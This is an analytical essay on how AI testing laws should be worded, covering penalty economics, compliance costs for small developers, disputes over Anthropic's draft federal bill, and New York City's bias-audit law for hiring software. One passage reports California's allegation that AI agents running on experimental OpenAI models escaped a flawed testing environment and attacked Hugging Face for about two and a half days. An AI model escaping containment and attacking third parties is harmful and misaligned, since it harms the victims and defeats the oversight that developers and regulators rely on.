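The example assumes a single penalty of a fixed size, which the developer always pays if it falls short. It leaves out reputation and any concern the developer has about hurting people. These give a real developer reasons to test for biological risk even if the law is very unclear. The zero in the last row is therefore what a developer would spend if the penalty were its only reason to test, and is a poor forecast of its actual budget.

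The firm is also indifferent to risk, treating a 5% chance of losing $20 million as equal to a certain loss of $1 million. Calfee and Craswell show in an appendix that when a firm that falls short has to pay for all the harm, disliking risk strengthens its tendency to do too much. A startup that would go bankrupt from one large penalty might therefore spend more than the table suggests, if it could raise the money.

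The model also has only one firm. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) studies many firms with different costs of care and concludes that some uncertainty can be useful. Under a clear requirement, firms with quite different costs all take the required amount of care. If the requirement is uncertain, firms with low costs take more care and the others take less, which is often what a well-informed regulator would have wanted. Firms also judge what is "reasonable" partly from their own circumstances, so a developer with biologists on its staff might assume that courts expect more of it. This supports open-ended duties, but the argument is theoretical, and part of the benefit would be lost if uncertainty led some firms to give up on compliance.

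Economists have not settled whether legal uncertainty more often leads firms to do too much or too little to comply. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls the existing result on deterrence ambiguous and offers a different framework. In that framework, less uncertainty tends to lead firms to take more compliant positions. An industry group that blames vague law for excessive testing and a campaigner who blames it for too little could both be right about different companies.

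### Fines in the actual laws

In the example, the penalty is twice the cost of the required testing. The American laws are much weaker. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* notes that SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's amended RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

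Suppose a California developer has promised $10 million of testing in its framework, and skipping it counts as one violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million, so the developer would save $9 million by skipping the tests and paying the penalty. Clearer wording would not change this, because a firm that cared only about the penalty would skip any test that cost more than $1 million, even if the law named it precisely. If the state could show twenty separate violations, the maximum would be $20 million and testing would cost less than the maximum penalty. How courts count violations could therefore affect testing budgets more than how the law words the duty.

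Fines can be much larger in the European Union, where Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined $300 million. If the fine in the model rises from $20 million to $300 million and the standard deviation stays at $8 million, the firm spends about $28.6 million, which leaves a 1% chance of the fine. That is almost three times what it would spend if the law were certain, whereas with the $20 million fine the same uncertainty cut its budget to zero.

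SB 1047's main penalties would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If only one poorly tested model in a hundred met that condition, a $10 million penalty would have had an expected cost of $100,000 for a firm deciding whether to test. The bill's vague wording would hardly have mattered to a firm thinking only about these penalties. The bill's opponents, who feared the cost of that wording, had more reason to worry about injunctions and private lawsuits than about these penalties.

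Large fines for breaching an unclear duty lead to wasteful testing, so raising fines until firms comply is not a simple remedy either. The traditional advice is to set the fine at the harm divided by the chance of punishment, so a firm with a 25% chance of punishment would pay four times the harm. Calfee and Craswell show that this is generally wrong for a fixed fine, because the right amount depends on how fast the chance of punishment falls as the firm takes more care. A legislature would struggle to estimate that rate for a duty no court has yet applied.

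### Fines and private lawsuits

A regulator can fine a developer for breaking a testing rule even if nothing goes wrong, unless the statute requires harm. A private plaintiff normally has to be injured before suing, and the damages depend on the injury. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 billion of damage, and the developer would have to pay for all of it, the developer's expected liability before release is $5 million. Testing can reduce that amount by helping the developer show that it was careful, and by making harm less likely if the developer acts on the results.

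A developer's incentive to spend on testing depends on how courts calculate damages. Under what Calfee and Craswell call full damages, a firm that falls slightly short of the legal standard pays for the whole loss, while a firm that does slightly more pays nothing. With billions of dollars at stake, a firm has a strong reason to overspend. Under incremental damages, it pays only for the extra harm its shortfall caused. A small shortfall then costs very little, and uncertainty can only lead the firm to do less than it should.

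American negligence law has elements of both. An injured person can claim the full loss, but has to show that the developer's carelessness caused it. Suppose a developer skipped a study with human participants and someone later used its model to make a weapon. The victims would have to argue that the study would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have changed its plans. If many such claims fail, the damages a developer can expect to pay shrink towards the incremental amount. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so damages do little to deter harm beyond that point. Private lawsuits therefore do the least to deter the largest catastrophes, which these statutes were written to prevent.

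### What a named test does to the budget

If the law names a test, the uncertainty in the model disappears. The chance of a penalty is 100% for a firm that skips the test and zero for one that runs it properly. The firm's legal budget then equals the cost of the test, provided the test costs less than the penalty.

Suppose a statute names a $3 million question set and sets a $20 million penalty for skipping it. A firm that would have spent $13.3 million under the moderately unclear duty now spends $3 million, and so does a firm that would have spent nothing under the very unclear duty. The statute reduces testing at the first firm and increases it at the second. To predict the effect of naming a test, a legislator needs to know what developers would otherwise do, and arguments on both sides often leave this out.

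Once the law names the question set, the penalty also stops being a reason to run any other test. Under the unclear duty with a standard deviation of $2 million, raising the budget from $10 million to $12 million cuts the chance of a penalty from 50% to 16%, which saves an expected $6.8 million. Under the named test, the extra $2 million does not reduce the chance of a penalty. It might even add legal risk, because if an additional study shows that the model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, the results could help a plaintiff prove that the company knew of the danger. The company would still have some reason to test further because of its reputation, its own wish to avoid a disaster, and ordinary negligence law, which the Illinois bill leaves in place.

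A legislature could keep spending up by naming a more expensive set of tests. If it named the full $10 million of work, the firm would do all of it and would not need the extra $3.3 million that it spent in case it guessed wrong. That would be a clear gain if those were the right tests, but if they missed the danger, the firm would have no legal reason to pay for others that might find it.

Naming a test should reduce disputes over whether a developer complied. Diver expected clear rules to produce fewer cases because both sides can predict the result. A developer that had plainly skipped the question set, for example, would have little reason to fight a fine. The lawsuits brought so far involve other kinds of dispute.

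### The lawsuits against OpenAI

No court appears to have decided whether a frontier developer did enough testing, and no published study appears to measure how the new laws have changed testing budgets. The closest cases are two that states brought against OpenAI in 2026, both under laws much older than frontier AI.

Florida, the first state to sue OpenAI, treats ChatGPT as a defective product and accuses the company of deceptive trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Fischer reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* that Florida's attorney general said OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings. That accusation is about how the company handled what it knew. A test named in law might have produced another warning, but it would not have made the company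 act on it.

California's case against OpenAI is more closely related to testing. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "in a flawed and exploitable testing environment" and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The state filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

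The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision, which covers conduct that harms a community at large. It does not cite SB 53. The unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, a small amount unless the court counts many violations. The state also wants an injunction, which could cost OpenAI much more if it restricts how the company develops its models.

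These are allegations, and OpenAI may defeat them. But they expose a gap in the spending model, in which testing can only make a company safer. California alleges that experiments on unreleased models caused the harm, so spending more on testing without better containment could have made it worse. A statute that named a biology test and a pass mark would not have covered this harm. OpenAI could have run the test correctly, published an accurate score and still faced the same lawsuit over what its agents did in July.

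## Do open-ended duties favour large companies, and would named tests help small ones?

Much of the cost of obeying a testing law is fixed, meaning that it does not grow with the business. A lawyer needs about as long to work out what "reasonable care" means for a startup as for a company a hundred times larger, and a biologist needs about as long for either company to write good test questions about laboratory work. Critics of open-ended duties conclude that vague laws shield large companies from competition, and that legislators could help small developers by naming the tests.

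### A $2 million bill for two companies

Suppose that legal advice, specialist staff, computing and outside assessors together cost a developer $2 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 million, and 0.04% for one with sales of $5 billion. If both normally keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the expense equals 40% of the small company's profit and 0.4% of the large one's. To recover the money, the small company would have to raise its prices by about 4%, while a large rival selling similar products would have to raise them by only about 0.04%.

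The large company would probably pay more than $2 million, because it releases more models, has more staff to train and attracts more attention from enforcers. But even five times that amount would be only 0.2% of its revenue. The two burdens would be equal as a share of revenue only if the large company's costs, like its sales, were a hundred times the small company's.

A law can also impose a cost on each model, which hurts some small firms more than the revenue figures suggest. A laboratory that sells one model to millions of customers pays for one assessment. A firm that builds 50 custom models for 50 business clients might pay $40,000 to assess each one, which also comes to $2 million, and it can pass the cost of each assessment on to only one client.

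The difference between the two companies would be the same under a precise law that required a $2 million test. Vague wording adds to the fixed cost because each firm has to interpret the law and choose its own tests, so the case for naming a test depends on how much of the total cost comes from that work.

### Evidence from other laws

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which authorities began enforcing in May 2018, contains many open-ended duties, such as the duty to take "appropriate" security measures. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. One week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these vendors had fallen by 15% for visitors from the EU. The sites were more likely to drop small vendors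 than large ones, and concentration among the vendors rose by 17%.

The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. In a market with only two vendors, a change from an even split to 70–30 would raise this measure by 16%, so the effect they found was substantial. Most of it had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators examined most closely.

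The vendors' own compliance costs may not explain this result, because website owners chose which vendors to drop. An owner who could not judge whether a little-known vendor obeyed the law may have felt safer with Google. The same could happen in AI if business customers worry about a supplier's legal position. A hospital choosing between a startup and a famous laboratory cannot easily tell whose testing was reasonable, and may pick the famous one for that reason alone. The study supports the worry that uncertain law favours large firms, but it had no comparison group subject to a more precise law, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from vague wording.

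American evidence suggests that complying with regulations takes the largest share of the wage bill at mid-sized employers, rather than the smallest ones. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) combined data on jobs at individual workplaces between 2002 and 2014 with descriptions of the tasks in each job to estimate this share. The average was about 1.3%. The share rose with the size of the workplace up to around 500 employees and then fell.

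One likely reason is that many laws exempt the smallest firms, and inspectors seldom visit them. A firm that outgrows the exemptions must meet the full requirements before it is large enough to spread the cost. The method may also understate small firms' costs, since it counts employees' time and small firms often hire outside lawyers or consultants instead. Even so, the result suggests that exempting small companies may move the problem to slightly larger ones.

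The best-known cost estimates for AI law come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda et al., 2021), which the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies prepared for the European Commission. The study estimated that a company without a quality management system (documented procedures for controlling how it develops its products) would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The set-up cost is 1.9% to 3.3% of a year's sales for a company with a turnover of €10 million, compared with about 0.02% to 0.03% for one with a turnover of €1 billion.

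Both sides should be careful with these figures, which the researchers calculated from assumed hours of work and wage rates before any company had complied with the law. The estimates cover high-risk systems, the AI Act's category for uses such as screening job applicants, but not frontier models. A company that already had a quality management system would pay much less. The study is good evidence that documentation and procedures have large fixed costs, but it does not estimate the cost of a biological weapons evaluation.

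### What frontier evaluations cost

No frontier developer appears to publish a full account of its evaluation spending, so any estimate has to combine figures for different parts of the work. Most of the public figures date from 2025.

Computing is often the cheapest part of testing. The testing company Artificial Analysis spent about $2,767 running OpenAI's o1 model through seven benchmarks, but only about $109 on the older GPT-4o, mainly because GPT-4o wrote much shorter answers (Wiggers, 2025, *The rise of AI 'reasoning' models is making benchmarking more expensive*). Agent tasks cost more, but still not a great deal. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine sets of tasks, with 21,730 attempts in all, for about $40,000, which is less than $2 an attempt, or roughly $4,400 a model.

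A serious search for dangerous abilities would cost more than these comparisons, because the evaluator has to give the model long tasks, good tools and many attempts. If 200 tasks needed ten attempts each at $50 an attempt, computing would cost $100,000. A small frontier developer could afford that, since it would already have spent far more on training the model.

Expert staff cost more than computing, mostly because good tests take a long time to design. The evaluation organisation METR paid skilled workers to attempt its agent tasks so that it could measure how hard they were for people. *HCAST* (Rein et al., 2025) describes 563 of these attempts, which took more than 1,500 hours. At $100 an hour, that time would cost more than $150,000, not counting the cost of inventing the tasks, recruiting the workers or checking the results. A developer that uses the finished tasks doesn't have to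 repeat this work, which is the main saving from any shared test. To build its own tests, it might need three specialists at a full cost of $400,000 each, or $1.2 million a year.

Prices for outside assessors are the hardest to find. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office put out a tender worth about €9.1 million for technical help with assessing general-purpose models. It divided the work into six contracts, averaging about €1.5 million each, on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The tender shows that specialist work on a single kind of risk can cost more than a million euros, but it is a poor guide to the price of assessing one model, because the contracts run for years and include building new tools.

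A developer that takes open-ended duties seriously could therefore plausibly spend $2 million a year, with perhaps $1.2 million going to staff, $500,000 to outside assessors, $200,000 to legal advice and $100,000 to computing. A cautious developer could spend several times as much. A large part of the $2 million pays for designing tests and interpreting the law, which are the costs a named test could remove.

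### Who has to comply

Defenders of the frontier laws reply that small firms mostly don't have to pay these costs. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, apply only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). The heavier duties also depend on the size of the company. The federal limits below come from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

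| Law or bill | Size limit | Main duty above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Annual revenue above $500M | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Annual revenue above $500M | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Revenue above $50M and at least $1B in AI development spending | Safety framework and yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Revenue above $5B and at least $10B in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

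The FRONTIER Act measures these amounts over the previous 36 months. Both the Act and SB 53 count a company together with its affiliates, so a large company cannot get under the size limits by placing its AI work in a small subsidiary. Frontier developers below the limits still have some duties. In California, they must publish a short report when they release a frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

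Because of these limits, most of the fixed-cost argument does not apply to SB 53. Under the $2 million budget, a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue would pay 0.4% of its revenue. That share is ten times what a $5 billion company would pay, which fits the American finding about mid-sized employers, but it is unlikely to put the company out of business.

The FRONTIER Act's large tier starts at a much lower revenue, where a $2 million bill would be 4% of revenue, as in the opening example. But a company in this tier has also spent at least $1 billion on developing AI in three years, or about $333 million a year, and the bill is 0.6% of that. Revenue is a misleading measure of what a young AI company can afford when investors pay most of its costs, since a company that can raise $1 billion can also pay for legal advice.

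Because of the revenue limits, a laboratory that raises billions of dollars but sells nothing would not have to publish a framework under any of these laws, however capable its models were. It could still cause harm through accidents, theft of the model or internal use.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) defended this general approach in comments on a California policy report. It argued that the danger of limiting innovation is greater where many startups are putting AI into areas such as healthcare, and smaller where a few large companies with stable funding build frontier models. This is a good reason not to assume that the CEPS figures for high-risk systems apply to frontier developers, though a weaker one if the legal definition of "frontier" grows to include the startups.

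A small firm could come under the FRONTIER Act by modifying an existing model. The Act counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later "substantial modification". A startup could download a model that another company trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, adapt it for tax advisers and sell the result. Whether the startup then counts as having trained a frontier model would depend partly on what regulators decide is substantial. It would have only the lighter duties, such as publishing a report, but it would still need advice to find out whether they applied. A precise definition of "substantial modification" would help small firms here more than a precise test would.

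### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

The argument about small firms intensified sharply on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would check developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the developers they checked could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The department could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court.

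David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected to the draft's threshold for frontier models, which would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53's threshold is ten times higher. In a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He later put the threshold at about one-hundredth of the computing power of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

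A rough calculation supports his point about startups. Suppose a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which many startups can raise. A run of 10²⁶ costs about $140 million, and one of 10²⁷ about $1.4 billion. If the price of computing halved every two years, a run at the lower limit of 10²⁵ would cost only $3.5 million after four years, so a fixed limit would cover more companies each year even if Congress never voted to change it.

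A $2 million compliance bill adds 14% to the cost of a small company's $14 million training run, but only about 0.14% to the cost of a large company's $1.4 billion run. Counting salaries and failed experiments would lower both percentages, but the gap between the two companies would remain.

There are good answers to the October objection. A lower limit catches capable models that need less computing power than their predecessors. Legislators can also keep the low limit and add a financial one, so that the law covers a cheap but powerful model from a wealthy company but not one from a startup. Anthropic itself proposed something like this in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which suggested exempting companies below roughly $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. The FRONTIER Act would also let an official raise its limits on computing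 power, revenue and spending, which addresses the word "eventually" in Sacks's complaint.

The 10²⁵ limit also looks odd given Anthropic's position on small firms. The legal publication Lawfare notes that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has repeatedly stressed that regulation should reduce the hurdles for smaller companies away from the frontier. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and criticises a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, that the draft translates the company's published policy framework into legislative language. Cimino added that the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law, which explains its omissions but not its low limit.

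Safety campaigners attacked the same draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set requirements for them or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Anthropic promised to revise the wording that would override state laws, and suggested later proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.

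Sacks and the campaigners could both be right, since a bill can cover too many companies and require too little of each. But their predictions about cost conflict. If auditors compete on price as Bullock expects, a startup might buy an undemanding audit for a few thousand dollars, and the fixed-cost problem would largely disappear. Such audits would reveal little about any model, whether the startup's or Anthropic's. If Congress responded by licensing auditors and requiring difficult tests, the audits would be more informative but harder for small firms to afford.

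### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei (2026) proposed a broader plan at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slower development at the frontier. Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his complaint about "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", which he thought a laboratory selling one family of models could bear most easily. He added that the plan does not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use, which is the per-model cost problem described earlier.

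VandeHei and Allen report the counterargument that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. That justifies testing some small models, but it doesn't show who should pay. A tax adviser's chatbot and a small model trained on virus genomes might cost the same to build, but only the virus model warrants an expensive biology evaluation. The law could account for this by basing test requirements on a model's subject or abilities, although somebody would need a cheap first test to decide which models qualify.

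Amodei also responds in the essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The company had also recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. These sacrifices make it harder to argue that the safety concerns are only a pretence. They don't refute the capture argument, however, because Anthropic could be entirely sincere and still benefit from regulation. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a company can gain from a rule that raises its own production costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more.

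The parts of the plan would also affect competition differently. Sacks's argument applies to audits and resident evaluators because they have large fixed costs. It fits less well with the plan's requirement that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The wait would mainly delay work at the frontier, where the leading company has the most to lose. It would barely affect a startup that builds on other companies' models, and a close competitor might use the delay to catch up.

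Not everyone who distrusts Anthropic's motives wants less regulation. After Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and argued that a race among a few unregulated companies was likely to lead to the worst outcomes. He wants Amodei to have less power over the rules, which could mean stricter rules.

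Sacks's own alternative has a fixed-cost problem too. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he argued in September for disciplining AI companies through product liability instead of a system of official approval. Under liability law, a company pays when its product injures someone, so a startup with few customers can expect to pay less than a company with millions. The startup would also avoid the cost of getting approval. But it would still have to work out what a court might consider a defective model, with no list of tests to follow, and one large judgment could bankrupt it.

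### When a named test is cheaper

A named test would save a small developer most of what it spends on designing tests and some of what it spends on legal advice. Whether its total costs fall depends on which test the law names. The table compares the $2 million budget with two invented alternatives, one where the law requires a question set that somebody else has already written and one where it requires the study with human participants.

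| Yearly cost | Open-ended duty | Ready-made question set | Study with participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | $200,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Specialist staff | $1,200,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Computing | $100,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Outside assessors, participants and laboratory | $500,000 | $40,000 | $2,300,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Share of $50M revenue | 4% | 0.4% | 6% |
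| Share of $5B revenue | 0.04% | 0.004% | 0.06% |

Naming the question set would cut the small company's bill by 90%, while naming the study would raise it by half. In every column, the bill as a share of revenue is 100 times as large for the small company as for the large one, so naming a test changes the size of the burden without making it more equal.

Under an open-ended duty, a startup that sells its model to 20 vetted laboratories could argue that using a question set and closely supervising its customers, instead of running the study, was reasonable in its circumstances. If the law names the study, the startup has to pay for it even if it has few customers.

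Access to facilities, experts and classified information can be a bigger obstacle than money. A biology study may need a laboratory with suitable containment and people who know how weapons programmes worked, and there are few of either. Much of the information needed to test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons is classified, so Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on the subject. A large developer can build a relationship with such an agency over several years. A startup that needs the same test before its release date would have to wait, unless the law required the agency to test every developer's models on equal terms.

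If the government ran the test and paid for it, small firms would gain the most, because taxpayers would bear the fixed cost. Governments can also reduce the cost of designing tests without requiring any. In 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute released Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations, which a startup can use whether or not the law names a test. Publishing tests can therefore provide some of the savings that people expect from naming them in law.

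A named test might also make it easier for small firms to win customers. After the GDPR took effect, websites were more likely to drop small vendors, possibly because they could not judge which vendors complied. A startup that passed the same official test as its largest competitor could use the result to reassure buyers. This helps only if buyers trust the test and it measures something they care about.

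### Who designs the test

Even if precise laws replaced vague ones, large companies could keep their advantage by helping to write them. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) warn in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies that make and sell AI are also among the main designers and promoters of evaluations. They compare evaluations with technical standards, the published specifications that govern things such as the quality of medical devices. Powerful companies have sometimes pushed for complicated technical standards because they raise barriers for potential competitors.

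A test could favour its designer even if nobody cheats. Suppose a large laboratory offers its own biology evaluation to the government, which puts it into law. The laboratory has already paid for the software, trained its staff and learned how to interpret strange results, while its competitors have to start from nothing. If the test requires 10,000 attempts because computing is cheap for the laboratory, its competitors have to pay for that many too.

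The usual protection is a procedure that gives other people a say. Abdu and Jacobs point out that the International Organization for Standardization has rules for voting, balanced representation and handling objections. Most AI evaluations have nothing comparable, and their designers often publish them with little concern for conflicts of interest. But taking part in a committee has a fixed cost too. An engineer who spends half the year in meetings might cost $200,000, which is 0.4% of revenue for the $50 million company and 0.004% for the $5 billion one. The companies that can spare the engineer will have more influence over the test.

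The essay draws on the history of technical standards and on what companies and governments have written. It does not measure whether any AI evaluation has kept a competitor out of the market. The essay does contain an argument for naming tests. Abdu and Jacobs observe that there is little agreement on which evaluations suit which purpose, so a company can choose the ones that make its model look good. A named test would remove that choice, but they doubt that making evaluations more like technical standards would solve the underlying political problem. They want the public interest represented when people decide what to measure.

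The danger of capture is greatest when legislators are in a hurry. In June 2026 Anthropic called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI had published its own proposal for federal regulation eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for specifying how federal law would override state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the plan depends. Most of these do not exist yet. If Congress required named tests next year, it could get them most quickly from the companies that already use them.

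Most of the small firms that could benefit from a named test are outside frontier AI. They sell or use software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. The EU's rules for high-risk systems ease some duties for these firms but do not exempt them. A simple statistical check of such software does not require a secure laboratory.

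## What happened when New York City required a specific test for hiring software?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from screening job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, with automated tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for racial and sex bias within the past year. The city's rules give the formula the auditor must use. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that no other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial algorithms before. The law is therefore the most direct trial so far of the claim that naming a test makes an AI law easier to follow and enforce. The results have been poor, but only partly because of the test itself.

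### From a statute to a formula

The City Council passed the law on 10 November 2021. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The audit must test for disparate impact, which means that a practice screens out one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. An employer must publish a summary of the results before using the tool, and must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. The statute does not give a calculation or specify what data to use, leaving the method to someone else.

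The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, took 17 months to write the final rule. Its first draft, in September 2022, compared the average scores of different groups. The draft attracted so many comments that DCWP planned a second hearing and postponed enforcement from January to April 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Delays Enforcement of Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* (2022). The second draft, in December, dropped the averages, required separate results for combinations of sex and race, and barred auditors with a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. When DCWP issued the final rule in April, it postponed enforcement again, to 5 July, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York City Delays Enforcement Date for AEDT Law*. The new date was almost 20 months after the council's vote, even though DCWP took the core of its formula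 from federal hiring guidelines written in the 1970s.

The delay did remove a bad measure, which compared groups' average scores. Suppose one group averages 50 points and another 70, a ratio of 0.71. A vendor could have raised the ratio to 150 ÷ 170, or 0.88, by adding 100 points to everybody's score, without changing anyone's rank. If the council had written averages into the statute, it would have had to vote again to correct the mistake.

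### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects some applicants and rejects others, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the rate of the most selected group to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70.

Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, and according to the city's guidance, it "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.70, or even 0.20, complies with this law by publishing the figure, although the employer may still be breaking separate laws against discrimination.

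Illinois has done almost the reverse. Since 1 January 2026 it has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to notify people, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An employer there has to worry about a ratio of 0.70 but has no official formula for calculating it.

The New York rules don't require a margin of error either. With 100 applicants in each group, a measured ratio of 0.70 is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.97. With 10,000 in each group, the range narrows to 0.68 to 0.72. DCWP left auditors to decide when an employer has enough data.

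Small groups make this worse, as an example in the city's rules shows. In it, a tool selects 215 of 412 white men and 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more of the women would have raised their ratio to 0.90. To avoid such results, the rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary still includes the group's numbers and the reason for leaving out the ratio.

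In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) call on the city to abolish this exception. Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells bias audits. They point out that Native Americans and Pacific Islanders each make up far less than 2% of New York's population. The exception could therefore exclude them from almost every audit. Wright and colleagues found that published audits had omitted a fifth of all ratios because of the exception. But publishing a ratio that one applicant can move from 0.79 to 0.90 would not protect anyone either. Combining data from several employers, which the rules allow, would help more.

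Combining data from several employers can also make an audit misleading. An employer may rely on a shared audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before, and the employers need not be hiring for similar jobs. A hospital could publish a reassuring ratio that mostly describes how the tool treated applicants for shop work. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also complain that the data can come from any place or period. They suspect, from the population figures in some published audits, that the data in those audits did not come from New York.

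### When every top score belongs to one group

Many tools give applicants a score and leave the selection to the employer. The auditor of such a tool finds the median score of all applicants, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each group's share by the highest group's share.

Suppose 200 people apply, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Half of each group scores 40. The other half of group A scores 60, while the other half of group B scores 90. The median score is 50 and half of each group scores above it, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews the 40 highest scorers, all of them will come from group B. The selection rates for interviews are zero for group A and 40% for group B, so the impact ratio for that decision is zero.

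*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples of this kind. In one, both groups have bell-shaped scores centred on 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. The median measure stays at 1.0 however different the spreads become. With standard deviations of 6 and 14, about 77 in every 1,000 people in the more varied group score above 70, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 in the other. A low cut-off would reverse the advantage, because the more varied group also has more very low scores.

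They also had records of 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten scoring models and passed anyone who scored above 50 out of 100. Testing each model for sex and for ethnicity made 20 comparisons. In four of them, at least one group fell below 0.8 under either the median measure or the company's real cut-off, but not both. The median measure missed a problem in three of these comparisons, and in the fourth it showed a problem that did not appear at the real cut-off.

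One of the three misses was narrow, with a ratio of 0.80 at the median and 0.79 at the cut-off. The other two were clearer, and both involved applicants of two or more ethnicities. One model had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cut-off, and another had 0.88 and 0.78. The median measure agreed with the real decisions in the other 16 comparisons. But this company's cut-off was in the middle of its scale, where the researchers expected the two measures to produce similar results.

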